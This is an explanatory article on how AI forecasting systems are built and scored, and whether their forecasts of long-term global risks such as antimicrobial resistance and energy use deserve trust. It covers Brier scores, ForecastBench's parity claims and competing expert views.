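# Validating AI systems as forecasters of large-scale global risks

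## What an AI forecast of a global risk is, and how forecasts are scored

An AI forecaster researches a question about the future and gives a probability or a range. It is built on a general language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude. People now ask these systems about global risks, meaning slow, worldwide problems such as the growth of energy use or antimicrobial resistance, where microbes evolve to survive the drugs that used to kill them. The outcomes may not be known for decades.

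Forecasting comes in two broad kinds. Statistical forecasters fit a mathematical model to a series of past numbers. Judgmental forecasters read news, reports and history and reason their way to a probability. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a technical report from the investment firm Bridgewater, illustrates the difference with real estate. Comparable properties give a decent idea of a property's price next year, but a news story that a nearby building has begun to tilt doesn't fit into a table of such data, although anybody can tell which way it will push the price. AI forecasters mostly do judgmental forecasting. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, finds that current evidence does not establish that language models can extend a series of numbers better than purpose-built statistical tools. This matters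 for resistance and energy, which people track largely through series of numbers.

### From question to probability

In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander tried an AI forecaster made by the company FutureSearch, which he described in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had recently started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, and Alexander asked the system how likely it was that the US rate of these infections would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had launched three subordinate agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes it returned a probability of 7%, with its reasons and a list of 212 sources. The forecast cost $8.

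*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps of an early system in detail, and many later systems follow the same outline. The language model first splits the question into smaller ones and turns each into a search query. For the cold question, these might be how far along the vaccines are, how many people would use a nasal spray every day, and what happened to colds during the lockdowns of 2020. Searching only for the original question tends to miss such information. For an election, that search brings up polls, while sub-questions also lead to campaign money and the state of the economy. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) reproduces a typical instruction, which tells the model to write down its sub-questions before proposing a fixed number of short queries.

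The searches return many irrelevant articles, so a model then rates each one, commonly from 1 (irrelevant) to 6 (most relevant). Halawi and colleagues showed the rating model only the title and first 250 words of each article, which cut the cost by 70%. They discarded the articles with low ratings, had a model summarise the rest, and passed the fifteen most relevant summaries on to the next step.

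Next, the model restates the question, writes arguments for and against the event, and weighs them to reach a first probability. It then checks that number for over- or underconfidence and compares it with the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. Halawi and colleagues collected six forecasts this way, three from a standard model and three from a version trained further on examples of successful reasoning. They combined the six with a trimmed mean, an average that leaves out the extremes. Much of the system's accuracy depends on the research step. Without the news search and the extra training, the system did about as well as a standard model answering from memory alone.

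Combining forecasts matters because single runs are unstable. Alur and colleagues trace the instability to missed evidence, wrong base rates that the model then fails to revise, and randomness in its output. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of recent analyses, 86% of the winners in an autumn 2025 tournament for forecasting bots combined several forecasts. A simple average is hard to improve on. When Alur and colleagues had a language model read all the individual forecasts and produce a final number, the result was substantially less accurate than the mean because the model gave outlying forecasts too much weight. They did improve on the mean with a supervisor model that looks for points of disagreement and runs further searches to resolve them. Averaging cancels only those errors that differ from one forecast to the next. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) cites evidence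 that the forecasts of frontier models can be highly correlated, so the best individual models do not automatically make the best group.

It is unclear how much of this machinery a system needs. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, January 2026) described two systems that had tied for second place on ForecastBench, a public benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters (people chosen for top accuracy in past forecasting tournaments). The company Cassi used the whole sequence of sub-questions, search, filtering and several models, followed by a final model that took their reasoning as input. xAI gave its model the question and some standard tools, ran it eight times and averaged the results. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* confirmed that Cassi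 had kept much the same architecture.

Some developers adjust the model's probability as a last step. Alur and colleagues found that language models give forecasts too close to 50%, so that an event with a true chance of 85% may get a forecast of 60%. They correct this with Platt scaling, which pushes probabilities towards the extremes and, in a simple form, raises the odds to a fixed power. With a power of 2, a forecast of 60% (odds of 1.5) becomes 69% (odds of 2.25), and a forecast of 7% becomes 0.6%. A developer can only choose the power by fitting it to questions with known answers. For a question about 2040, those answers come from events much closer to the present, yet the adjustment can change the forecast twelvefold. Cassi omits this step, based on a finding that current models' probabilities already match how often events happen fairly well.

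The product's documentation, FutureSearch's *Forecast*, describes two further features that bear on global risks. The tool keeps yes-or-no answers between 3% and 97%, and the 3% floor would overstate a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe thirtyfold. (Alexander got 1% from the company's system in July on a different question, about a US–China treaty to slow AI, so the limit is either newer or not universal.) The tool also reconciles each new answer with shared causes that it has inferred from thousands of earlier forecasts, so its answers to related questions are not separate pieces of evidence unless the user switches the feature off. FutureSearch reports that this feature improved all nine of the forecasters it tested on its own benchmark, four of them significantly.

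### A forecast that nobody can score yet

The explanation given with the 7% forecast lists several obstacles that must all be overcome. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and fifty years of work on vaccines against them have failed. The project plans to bring products to market in five to seven years or more, on a budget of under $500 million, which leaves little time for trials, approval and mass use before 2040. Many people may not bother to use a spray regularly against a mild illness. The United States has no routine count of colds across its population, and the pandemic distorted the figures for 2020 to 2026, so even a real halving might be impossible to demonstrate. If there are four obstacles, and the chance of overcoming each is 50% given that the earlier ones have been overcome, the chance of overcoming all four is about 6%.

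The list is sensible, but it does not show where the number came from. Xu and colleagues warn that an agent can write out coherent reasoning and still reach a conclusion that the reasoning does not support, and that this is particularly hard to detect in forecasting, where nobody knows the outcome yet. Alexander instead compared the number with two other forecasts. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how one reads the wording. This agreement makes a gross error less likely, but it is weaker evidence of accuracy, since all three could draw on the same public material and share its mistakes.

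A forecast can get a proper score only after resolution, when a rule determines the question's official answer. Halawi and colleagues give the example of a question that opened on 17 April 2023 and asked whether SpaceX's Starship would lift off before 1 May. The rule required the rocket to leave the launchpad intact and under its own power by 11:59 pm Eastern Time on 30 April. It did so on 20 April, and the question resolved "yes". A rule for the cold question would have to specify whether the number of colds must halve or the number of people who catch one in a given year, and who does the counting. Even with good rules, resolution takes work. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), at FutureSearch, used AI research agents to write 1,499 questions and used agents again several months later to find the answers.

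Xu and colleagues define the forecaster's task as estimating P(Z = 1 | *I*ₜ), the probability that the outcome Z is "yes" given the information *I* available at time *t*. The horizon is the time from *t* to the later resolution date τ. The average question in the data of Halawi and colleagues resolved after 42 days, while the cold question has a horizon more than a hundred times as long.

The first results from a batch of long-term questions are also a biased sample. A question such as "will this happen by 2040?" can resolve early only as "yes", because a "no" can't be confirmed until the deadline. Anyone who scores such a batch in 2030 will therefore be scoring mostly events that happened, and a forecaster that gave every event a high probability will look better than it should.

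Only a forecast, such as "There is a 30% chance that resistant infections double by 2050," can be scored this way. A projection describes what would happen under stated assumptions, without estimating how likely those assumptions are. "If antibiotic use keeps growing at today's pace, resistant infections will double by 2050" is a projection. If antibiotic use grows at a different pace, the number of infections will not show whether the projection was right. Much published work on resistance deaths and energy use consists of projections. A conditional forecast falls between the two. It gives the probability of one event if another happens, and it can be scored only if that condition is met.

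### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Good probabilities have two properties that are easy to confuse, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, about 30% of the events that a forecaster gives a 30% probability should occur. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

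An example shows how they differ. Suppose five countries each publish the yearly share of cases of a common bloodstream infection that resist the standard drug. Three forecasters each give a probability, for every country, that next year's share will be higher than this year's. In the past the share has risen 40% of the time, which is the base rate. This time it rises in countries A and D.

| Country | Did the share rise? | Analyst | Base-rate forecaster | Alarmist |
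|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 80% | 40% | 90% |
| B | No | 30% | 40% | 80% |
| C | No | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| D | Yes | 70% | 40% | 90% |
| E | No | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| Brier score | | 0.054 | 0.240 | 0.302 |
| Skill against the base rate | | 0.78 | 0 | −0.26 |

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over the questions. Lower scores are better. The analyst's differences are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. Their squares add up to 0.27, and dividing by five gives a Brier score of 0.054. A forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

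The base-rate forecaster gave each of the five countries a 40% chance, and resistance rose in two of them, so the calibration is perfect. But identical forecasts can't help a health ministry tell which country to worry about. The alarmist gave both countries where resistance rose higher probabilities than the other three, which is perfect discrimination, but the probabilities add up to 3.9 expected rises and only two occurred. The analyst does well on both calibration and discrimination, with 2.1 expected rises and the highest probabilities for the two countries where resistance rose, though five questions are far too few to rule out luck.

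Skill measures the improvement over a baseline, a simple forecast such as "no change", the base rate or a market price. The usual formula is

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score).

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, one that matches the baseline has a skill of 0, and one that does worse than the baseline has a negative skill. With the base-rate forecaster's score of 0.240 as the baseline, the analyst's skill is 1 − 0.054 ÷ 0.240, or about 0.78. The base-rate forecaster has a skill of 0 even though it is perfectly calibrated.

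A skill score is hard to interpret without knowing the baseline. The system of Halawi and colleagues had a Brier score of 0.179 in 2024. Its skill is 0.28 against a forecaster who always says 50%. The combined forecast of the human crowd scored 0.149 on the same questions, so the system's skill against the crowd is −0.20.

Forecasters cannot improve their expected Brier score by reporting a probability other than the one they believe. If an event has a true chance of 30%, a forecaster who says 30% can expect a score of 0.21, while one who says 10% or 50% can expect a worse score of 0.25. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Proper scores also exist for forecasts given as ranges. A forecaster's 80% ranges are calibrated if about 80% of them contain the true value.

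Scores do a poor job of separating good forecasts from bad ones when events are rare. If a disaster strikes in 2% of years, a forecaster who gives it a 2% chance every year will average 0.0196 over the long run, and one who calls it impossible will average 0.0200. The scores are almost the same, although the first forecast is far more useful. The cold question has a similar problem. If the halving does not happen, the 7% forecast will score 0.0049 and a 1% forecast would have scored 0.0001, but one outcome is not enough to tell which was the better judgment.

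The most important forecasts of global risks take the longest to resolve. They concern few independent events, since there is only one world energy system and resistant microbes cross borders. Publishing a forecast may also change what people do, so a warning can score badly because governments acted on it and prevented the harm.

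## Four views on when such forecasts deserve trust

Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 today, so anyone who acts on one needs another reason to trust it. Companies that sell AI forecasts point to their record on resolved questions. More cautious observers want a separate record for each type of question. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no existing method can estimate the probability of an unprecedented risk well enough to base policy on it. Ezra Karger, an economist who directs research at the Forecasting Research Institute, thinks such an estimate is worth writing down even if nobody can confirm that it is reliable.

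### Start using them now

Dan Schwarz, the chief executive of FutureSearch, argues that every decision contains a forecast. A foundation that funds work on a new antibiotic is betting that the drug will reach patients, even if nobody writes down a probability. If he is right, people who decide without an AI forecast are usually relying on somebody's hunch instead.

In The Transcript Desk's edited interview *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Schwarz also gives a reason to expect accuracy on one subject to carry over to another. He estimates that more than 80% of forecasting is research and reasoning about things anyone can verify in the present. FutureSearch's early systems often failed because they had the facts wrong about, say, the war in Ukraine. A system that has learned to find the facts about a war should be able to find them about hospital infections too.

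The newsletter Telling the Future (2026) makes a similar argument about the judgment that remains. Its author used to think that AI lacked the feel for events that people get from experience. He now thinks that human forecasters often rely on it because a full analysis would take too long. An AI system can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, and one read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia.

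These arguments are most convincing for questions that resolve soon. Knowing exactly how things stand today helps a lot in predicting how they will stand in six weeks, but much less in predicting how they will stand in 2050. For such distant questions, research may be 80% of the work and still remove only a little of the uncertainty.

Price is another reason to start now. As Alexander pointed out on Astral Codex Ten in July, a team of human superforecasters can cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks, so only a few institutions hire them, and only for a few important questions. An AI system that only matched their accuracy would let far more people get forecasts.

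Some companies already sell conditional forecasts. According to a later post on Astral Codex Ten, Cassi is pretty confident in its own and says that it provides them to paying institutions. FutureSearch instead sells estimates of what a decision would cause, and its *Introducing Decision Forecasts* illustrates the difference with an example. The company asked the model Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause an event with more than $1 billion in damages. The model gave 62% if the United States passed a law before the end of 2026 pausing the training of the most advanced AI, and 8% if it did not. The model's explanation was that Congress would pass a pause only after some great shock, and that a disaster was likely in a world with such a shock, not that the pause itself would cause disasters.

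Some invented numbers show how misleading this can be. Suppose that a shock occurs in 90% of the cases with a pause and in 5% of those without. After a shock, the chance of disaster is 65% with a pause and 70% without. If there is no shock, it is 4% with a pause and 5% without. The pause helps either way. Yet the conditional forecasts are

with a pause: 0.90 × 65% + 0.10 × 4% = 59%

without a pause: 0.05 × 70% + 0.95 × 5% = 8%.

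To estimate the effect of the pause itself, a forecaster has to give the shock the same probability in both cases. If that probability is 6%, the chance of disaster is 7.7% with a pause and 8.9% without one.

FutureSearch tells its system to imagine advising someone who is about to decide, and to forecast the outcome under each option, instead of doing this arithmetic. The company expects a causal answer only if a specific person is deciding, supplies the context, decides soon and can't easily reverse the decision. A charity awarding a grant fits this description well, but a government usually doesn't, because legislatures decide collectively and can repeal what they pass. FutureSearch admits it has not fixed its own example of the pause. The company calls its forecaster validated, but the record it cites is for ordinary forecasts. Its evidence for the causal ones is that their reasoning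 looks as good as a great human adviser's.

Most of the people who want to start now have something to sell. FutureSearch and Cassi make their money from forecasts, *Telling the Future* is by someone who works with their competitor Preseen, and FutureSearch gave Alexander free access to its system. Their sales are some evidence of quality, but how much depends on the buyer. Preseen's co-founder says in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that hedge funds are normally the quickest to buy. A fund can find out fairly soon whether its forecasts make money. Another company, Mantic, has worked for the British government, and a ministry that bought a forecast for 2050 would not find out soon whether it was right.

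Schwarz has a commercial interest in AI forecasting, but he told his interviewers that benchmarks, tournaments and trading profits are each not very credible on their own. He also said that one of the best forecasters he has worked with expects to lose to AI on near-term questions but to have a huge edge in a world that AI has transformed. Schwarz thinks AI would catch up there too, but concedes that this is hard to test.

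### Test each type of question separately

Alexander has since set out an agenda for the field on Astral Codex Ten. He accepts that AI forecasters match or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and wants to know how their performance declines on other types. He discusses conditional questions, causal questions, questions about AI progress and long-term questions.

AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute's experts expect gradual improvement. A promising method exists for causal questions, but no studies have tested how well it works. A forecaster can go through every combination of background conditions, as with the shock above, and then change only the decision. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations, far too many for a person but manageable for an AI system.

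AI progress is unusual in that top human forecasters and AI systems have both underestimated it year after year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) that year, and Alexander counts this forecast among the failures. Some experts treat the underestimates as a single large miss, because all AI capabilities tend to rise together, and don't expect a similar one in future. Others suspect the forecasting method. Good forecasters usually start from a base rate and adjust it slightly, which may work badly in a field that keeps breaking with its past. If the method is at fault, forecasts of electricity use in countries building many data centres could have the same problem.

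Long-term questions have the least evidence because researchers might have to wait fifty years for a result. Alexander cites only one study of 25-year forecasts, and it is about human forecasters.

Questions about global risks often belong to more than one of these types. "Would a ban on routine antibiotics in farming reduce resistant infections by 2050?" is both causal and long-term. A system's good record at forecasting elections a month ahead is weak evidence that it can answer either type of question well.

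Subject matter may matter as much as the form of the question. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* divides ForecastBench's questions into two groups. Some come from standard data series, such as interest rates and temperatures, where AI has plenty of history and clear base rates. Others come from public forecasting platforms, and some of these are more like the questions Good Judgment's clients ask, about topics such as emerging risks and political situations with little data. A high overall score could therefore hide weakness on the questions that people would pay to have answered. Good Judgment has an interest in finding such weaknesses because it sells the forecasts of human superforecasters, but the point is fair.

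*Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us*, an essay on why so few organisations use forecasting, notes that a good past average means little to someone who faces a single high-stakes decision. That person's problem is often specific, complex and secret, and unlike anything in a public tournament. The obvious remedy is to let decision makers set some of the test questions. Metaculus (2026), which runs tournaments for humans and AI systems, presents its benchmark FutureEval partly as a way to learn when people can rely on AI forecasts. The benchmark covers many subjects, but its questions come from Metaculus rather than from decision makers.

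Requiring a separate record for each type of question lets users dismiss any forecast they dislike if they decide the question's type after seeing the answer. Somebody therefore has to define the types beforehand. When FutureSearch's system gave a 1% chance to the US–China treaty that Alexander's movement was campaigning for, he decided that AI forecasters are not good at that kind of question. He may well be right, since AI experts have sometimes beaten superforecasters on the future of AI. But he admits that his reaction looks bad, because he had just predicted that other people would be too stubborn to trust the systems. A second weakness is that narrower types contain fewer resolved questions.

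### Keep probabilities of unprecedented risks out of policy

Narayanan and Kapoor have a more basic objection, which they first made in 2024 about the risk of human extinction from AI, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology). If somebody announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, a sensible person would ask for the evidence. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a theory or an appeal to good judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three fail for extinction by AI.

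Most estimates of risk come from past cases. A car insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, who form what forecasters call a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some intuition. For car accidents, the choice might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. The choice matters more in politics, where a forecaster in 2015 could have classed a Greek exit from the euro as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Extinction by AI resembles past events even less. People have compared it to the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these comparisons helps to show whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

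A good theory can make up for missing cases. No asteroid has ended civilisation, but scientists can work out how rare large impacts are from the thousands of small ones they have observed. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin world agriculture. This works because an asteroid strike is purely physical, whereas the unknowns with AI are technical progress and politics. Some researchers have estimated how much computing human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this method far shakier than the asteroid model, and it doesn't address loss of control.

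Forecasters are left with judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of human extinction by AI before 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%, and a quarter of the superforecasters said practically zero. Participants debated for months and could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or to take up forecasting.

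Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't settle whom to believe. If a brilliant election forecaster predicted an alien landing, nobody would treat their record on elections as evidence for it. Scores also do little to expose people who exaggerate small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with the probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. One reports each probability exactly, while the other does the same but never goes below 1%. This floor worsens the average Brier score by only about 0.0000003. By their calculation, each forecaster would have to make on the order of a trillion forecasts for the better one to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead.

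This number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out and roughly 80,000 questions are enough. If every question is about an event with a true chance below 1%, it takes only about 800. So it is possible to detect exaggerated small risks, given hundreds of separate rare events. Disease outbreaks or large power cuts might supply that many, but extinction can't.

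The last part of the argument is political. People can ignore a betting tip, but a government that restricts what they may do owes them a justification. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on publishing AI models for anyone to use, which would cost some companies a great deal and others nothing. They don't object to such forecasts in research or private business. They recommend that governments adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

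One reader commented on the essay that the risk could be high as well as low, so the policies should also do some good if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, since they are the ones citing probabilities. This is a good answer to someone who defends a ban by citing a probability, but it doesn't show that inaction is safe.

When the essay was republished in 2026, AI as Normal Technology added that the problem is specific to existential risk from AI and that putting numbers on forecasts is good in general. Narayanan, who co-wrote the essay, also advises a panel of AI experts that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys.

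Drug resistance and energy use do have long data series, past cases and some theory. On the scale from coin tosses to extinction, a country's electricity use next year belongs near car accidents. The world's energy mix in 2060 is much closer to the extinction end, because even a century of data contains only two non-overlapping 35-year periods. A worldwide epidemic of a microbe that no drug can treat would be near that end too, however many years of hospital records there were.

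The political part of the argument applies more broadly. Rules about antibiotics and fuel also burden people who will want to know the reasons for them, and an AI forecaster's stated reasons may not be what produced its forecast. But Narayanan and Kapoor ask for less justification when less is at stake. By that standard, a forecast would need much less justification to help a health ministry decide where to put a new laboratory than to support a ban.

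### Write the number down anyway

Karger defends recorded probabilities without claiming that they are accurate. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he observes that politicians who debate these risks already assume they are big enough to matter, but hardly anyone says how big. Even if the experts and the superforecasters are both wrong, their published numbers give the debate a starting point, because a participant can say "I am much less worried than these people" and explain why.

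Karger compares this with inflation. The Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected forecasts of US inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s, and Federal Reserve researchers follow them closely. He wants a similar series for existential risks, to show how beliefs about them change and which policies people expect to work.

The comparison with inflation surveys is weaker than it sounds. Inflation figures come out every month, so economists can learn how wrong the survey tends to be. Expected inflation also matters in itself, since workers who expect higher prices ask for higher wages. Neither point applies to extinction forecasts. The comparison supports only the more modest claim that a record of beliefs shows who disagrees, and about what.

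One example comes from Karger's institute, which brought together 22 people, some of whom put the risk from AI by 2100 at about 25% and the rest at about 0.1%. They looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might change their minds. The best one would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point on average. For a wider set of AI disasters over the next 1,000 years, however, the worried group gave a 40% chance and the sceptics gave 30%. A large part of the dispute was about timing. This would have been hard to discover if the participants had only called themselves worried or unworried, and the numbers helped show it whether or not any of them was right.

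Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that numbers can also do harm, because experts turn vague fears into precise-looking figures that policymakers then interpret as vague fears again. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Published estimates may also influence the next round of forecasters, who then appear to agree. Karger admits that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that policymakers find it hard to rely on a number without an explanation. Molly Hickman replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for rare or unique events are useful in general and can be useful for policy. She disclosed that she worked for Metaculus. Karger also has a stake, because his institute runs the kind of survey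 he recommends.

He was talking about forecasts by people. An economist's forecast usually changes because something has changed the economist's mind, whereas an AI forecaster's may change simply because the company has installed a new model. To find out whether that happened, someone would have to keep the old model and ask it again. Even so, there is a strong practical reason to record AI forecasts now, because people in 2040 will be able to score only the forecasts that were written down.

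### Where the views part

These people agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to a company using forecasts at its own risk, and Schwarz doesn't claim that anybody has validated a forecast for 2050. They disagree about how much the available evidence is worth, beginning with AI's forecasting record so far. The Forecasting Research Institute believes that AI probably now forecasts as well as superforecasters, while Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, objects that no system on the same benchmark has reliably beaten the market prices it was given. If the systems have little skill of their own, they have little to apply to harder questions.

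Another dispute is whether past events can serve as tests. FutureSearch mostly evaluates its systems on questions from some months ago, using a snapshot of the internet from that time, and can judge a new model within a day. If such tests are sound, and if they work for much older events, Alexander could have his long-term record without waiting. If information about the outcomes leaks into the tests, the scores will be too high. Even without leaks, a test over months doesn't show whether the skill extends to forecasts over decades. Schwarz's argument about research gives some reason to hope that it does, but the underestimates of AI progress suggest that good forecasters can make the same mistake when the world changes quickly.

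Forecasters can also make a question easy to score by making it less important. Metaculus users gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. The question is decided by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, so Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the number, but they think such exams mean little for policy. Similarly, the share of resistant samples in hospital laboratories is much easier to measure than the number of deaths that resistance causes.

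When no outcome is available, forecasts have to be judged another way. FutureSearch looks at the quality of its system's reasoning. The Forecasting Research Institute has rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this avoids long waits, but not that it solves the problems of missing reference classes or very rare events. The number of resolved questions needed is also unsettled, because it can be 800 or a trillion depending on how the test is designed.

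Finally, they worry about different mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about governments taking away people's freedom because of a made-up number. Schwarz and Alexander worry more about people making decisions on a hunch when a better forecast would have cost a few dollars. With antibiotic resistance, a false alarm could keep antibiotics from patients who need them, and a late warning could leave doctors with drugs that no longer work.

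## How accurate AI forecasters are now

Most of the public evidence on AI forecasting comes from ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and from contests on the forecasting platform Metaculus. In both, AI systems forecast events that have not happened yet, so they can't have read the answers. (Companies also cite tests on past events and their betting profits, which are harder to interpret.) The best AI systems now do about as well as very good human forecasters on both ForecastBench and Metaculus. But the human forecasts on ForecastBench date from July 2024, and on half of its questions everyone starts from a betting market's estimate, which people rarely have for a global risk.

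### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench releases 500 questions every two weeks. Half are market questions, which come from websites where people bet on events or predict them, such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gives examples from September 2025, including whether US health authorities would report at least 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before 2026 and whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. The other half are dataset questions, which a program generates from templates and data such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. A dataset question could be whether a share price will be higher in a month than it is today.

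The institute regards market questions as the better test of human-like skill. Many of them are about new, one-off events, which lack the long history that helps AI on dataset questions.

ForecastBench includes a crowd estimate with each market question. For questions from betting sites, this is the market price. A contract that pays $1 if an event happens might cost 36 cents, which suggests that bettors put the chance at about 36%. Metaculus has no bets, so ForecastBench uses the crowd's forecast instead. It records the estimate when it builds the question set, ten days before the forecasts are due. The superforecasters also had this estimate, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

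Forecasters who enter at different times answer different questions, and a Brier score depends heavily on how hard the questions were. ForecastBench therefore adjusts for difficulty. Dominus, a pseudonymous author who worked through the benchmark's public code in August 2026, explains how. For each market question in the main ranking, the program takes the squared error of the forecast and subtracts the squared error of the market price. Suppose the market gives an event 70% and a forecaster gives it 80%. If the event happens, the adjusted score is

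0.2² − 0.3² = 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05.

A negative score means the forecaster beat the market. If the event does not happen, the score is 0.64 − 0.49 = +0.15. Dataset questions have no market price, so the program estimates their difficulty from how well AI models did on them.

The market price in this calculation dates from the day the forecasts were due, so it reflects ten more days of news than the price the forecasters saw. Over 3,175 questions, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. A forecaster who copied the price they saw would therefore get an adjusted score of about +0.0076 and appear to do slightly worse than the market.

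Finally, the program converts the result to the Brier Index, which runs from 0 to 100. It adds the average difficulty of all the market questions back to the adjusted score, takes the square root, subtracts that from 1 and multiplies by 100. A forecaster who always says 50% gets about 50. The overall score gives equal weight to the market half and the dataset half.

### The claim of parity

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. The leading system came from Cassi, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI had managed before. (An anonymous entry did so as well.)

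The institute tested whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters. For Cassi the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's two entries and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05, and none of these is. This doesn't show that the systems are as accurate as superforecasters, because a test with few enough questions would fail to distinguish even a poor forecaster from a superforecaster.

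The institute cautioned that the margins of error overlap a great deal, that the results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead, and that the ranking may shift as more questions resolve. It also said the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation from 2024, which grows less reliable with time. To fix this, it planned to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026, but no results from that round seem to have appeared yet.

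The evidence for AI is stronger on dataset questions, where AI systems matched the superforecasters in May. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary table that covers only these questions. A system can appear in that table once 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, which typically takes about ten days. Predicting a number a week ahead is useful, but it is very different from forecasting energy use in 2050.

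### Superforecasters from July 2024

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment replied that the human forecasts used in the comparison were two years old. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered once, on 21 July 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. The superforecasters worked largely alone and had little opportunity to update their forecasts. Good Judgment points to randomised trials in which teams consistently beat individuals, so people who discussed the questions and revised their answers would probably have done better.

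A reader of an earlier report by the Forecasting Research Institute had the opposite complaint, that the comparison was unfair to the AI. It set a single language model against the median of a crowd, which is typically more accurate than any one of its members. Both complaints are reasonable, because the superforecasters benefited from averaging but not from discussion. The reader's complaint matters less now that Cassi's system also combines several models.

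A more serious difficulty is that the AI systems and the superforecasters never answered the same questions. According to Dominus, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved, with a Brier score of 0.0830 for the superforecasters and 0.1003 for the market. This gives the superforecasters a skill of 0.17 against the market and an adjusted score of −0.0173. Cassi's adjusted score, on later questions, is −0.0220. Both adjusted scores are measured against the market, which may have been more accurate on one set of questions than on the other. If market prices are more accurate in 2026 than in 2024, perhaps because some people now bet with the help of AI, the market was harder for Cassi to beat.

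The average forecaster finds it easier to beat the market when the market's forecast is uncertain, so a set with many uncertain questions could inflate the score of whoever answered it. When Dominus corrected for this, the superforecasters' score changed only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

The small number of questions leaves much more doubt. The 95% interval for the superforecasters' margin over the market runs from 0.0016 to 0.0354, and Cassi's from 0.0055 to 0.0403. Cassi's lead over the superforecasters is 0.0047. In the earlier example, with a forecast of 80% and a market price of 70%, the outcome changed the adjusted score by 0.20. If two such questions out of the 57 had resolved the other way, in the superforecasters' favour, their average would have improved by 0.007, enough to put them ahead of Cassi.

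The published index makes progress hard to follow. In April 2026 Good Judgment correctly reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August they trailed Cassi by 75.6 to 76.6. The superforecasters' index fell even though their forecasts had not changed, because the questions in the pool had become harder, which lowers everyone's index.

It makes more sense to measure each side against the market at the time. The newer market price would have scored 76.3 in early April, slightly ahead of the best AI's 75.8, and 72.3 in August, more than four points behind Cassi's 76.6. The best AI entry therefore gained much more on the market in those four months than the 0.8-point rise in the top AI score suggests. Some of the gain may be luck, since the leader among several hundred entries has usually had some luck as well as skill.

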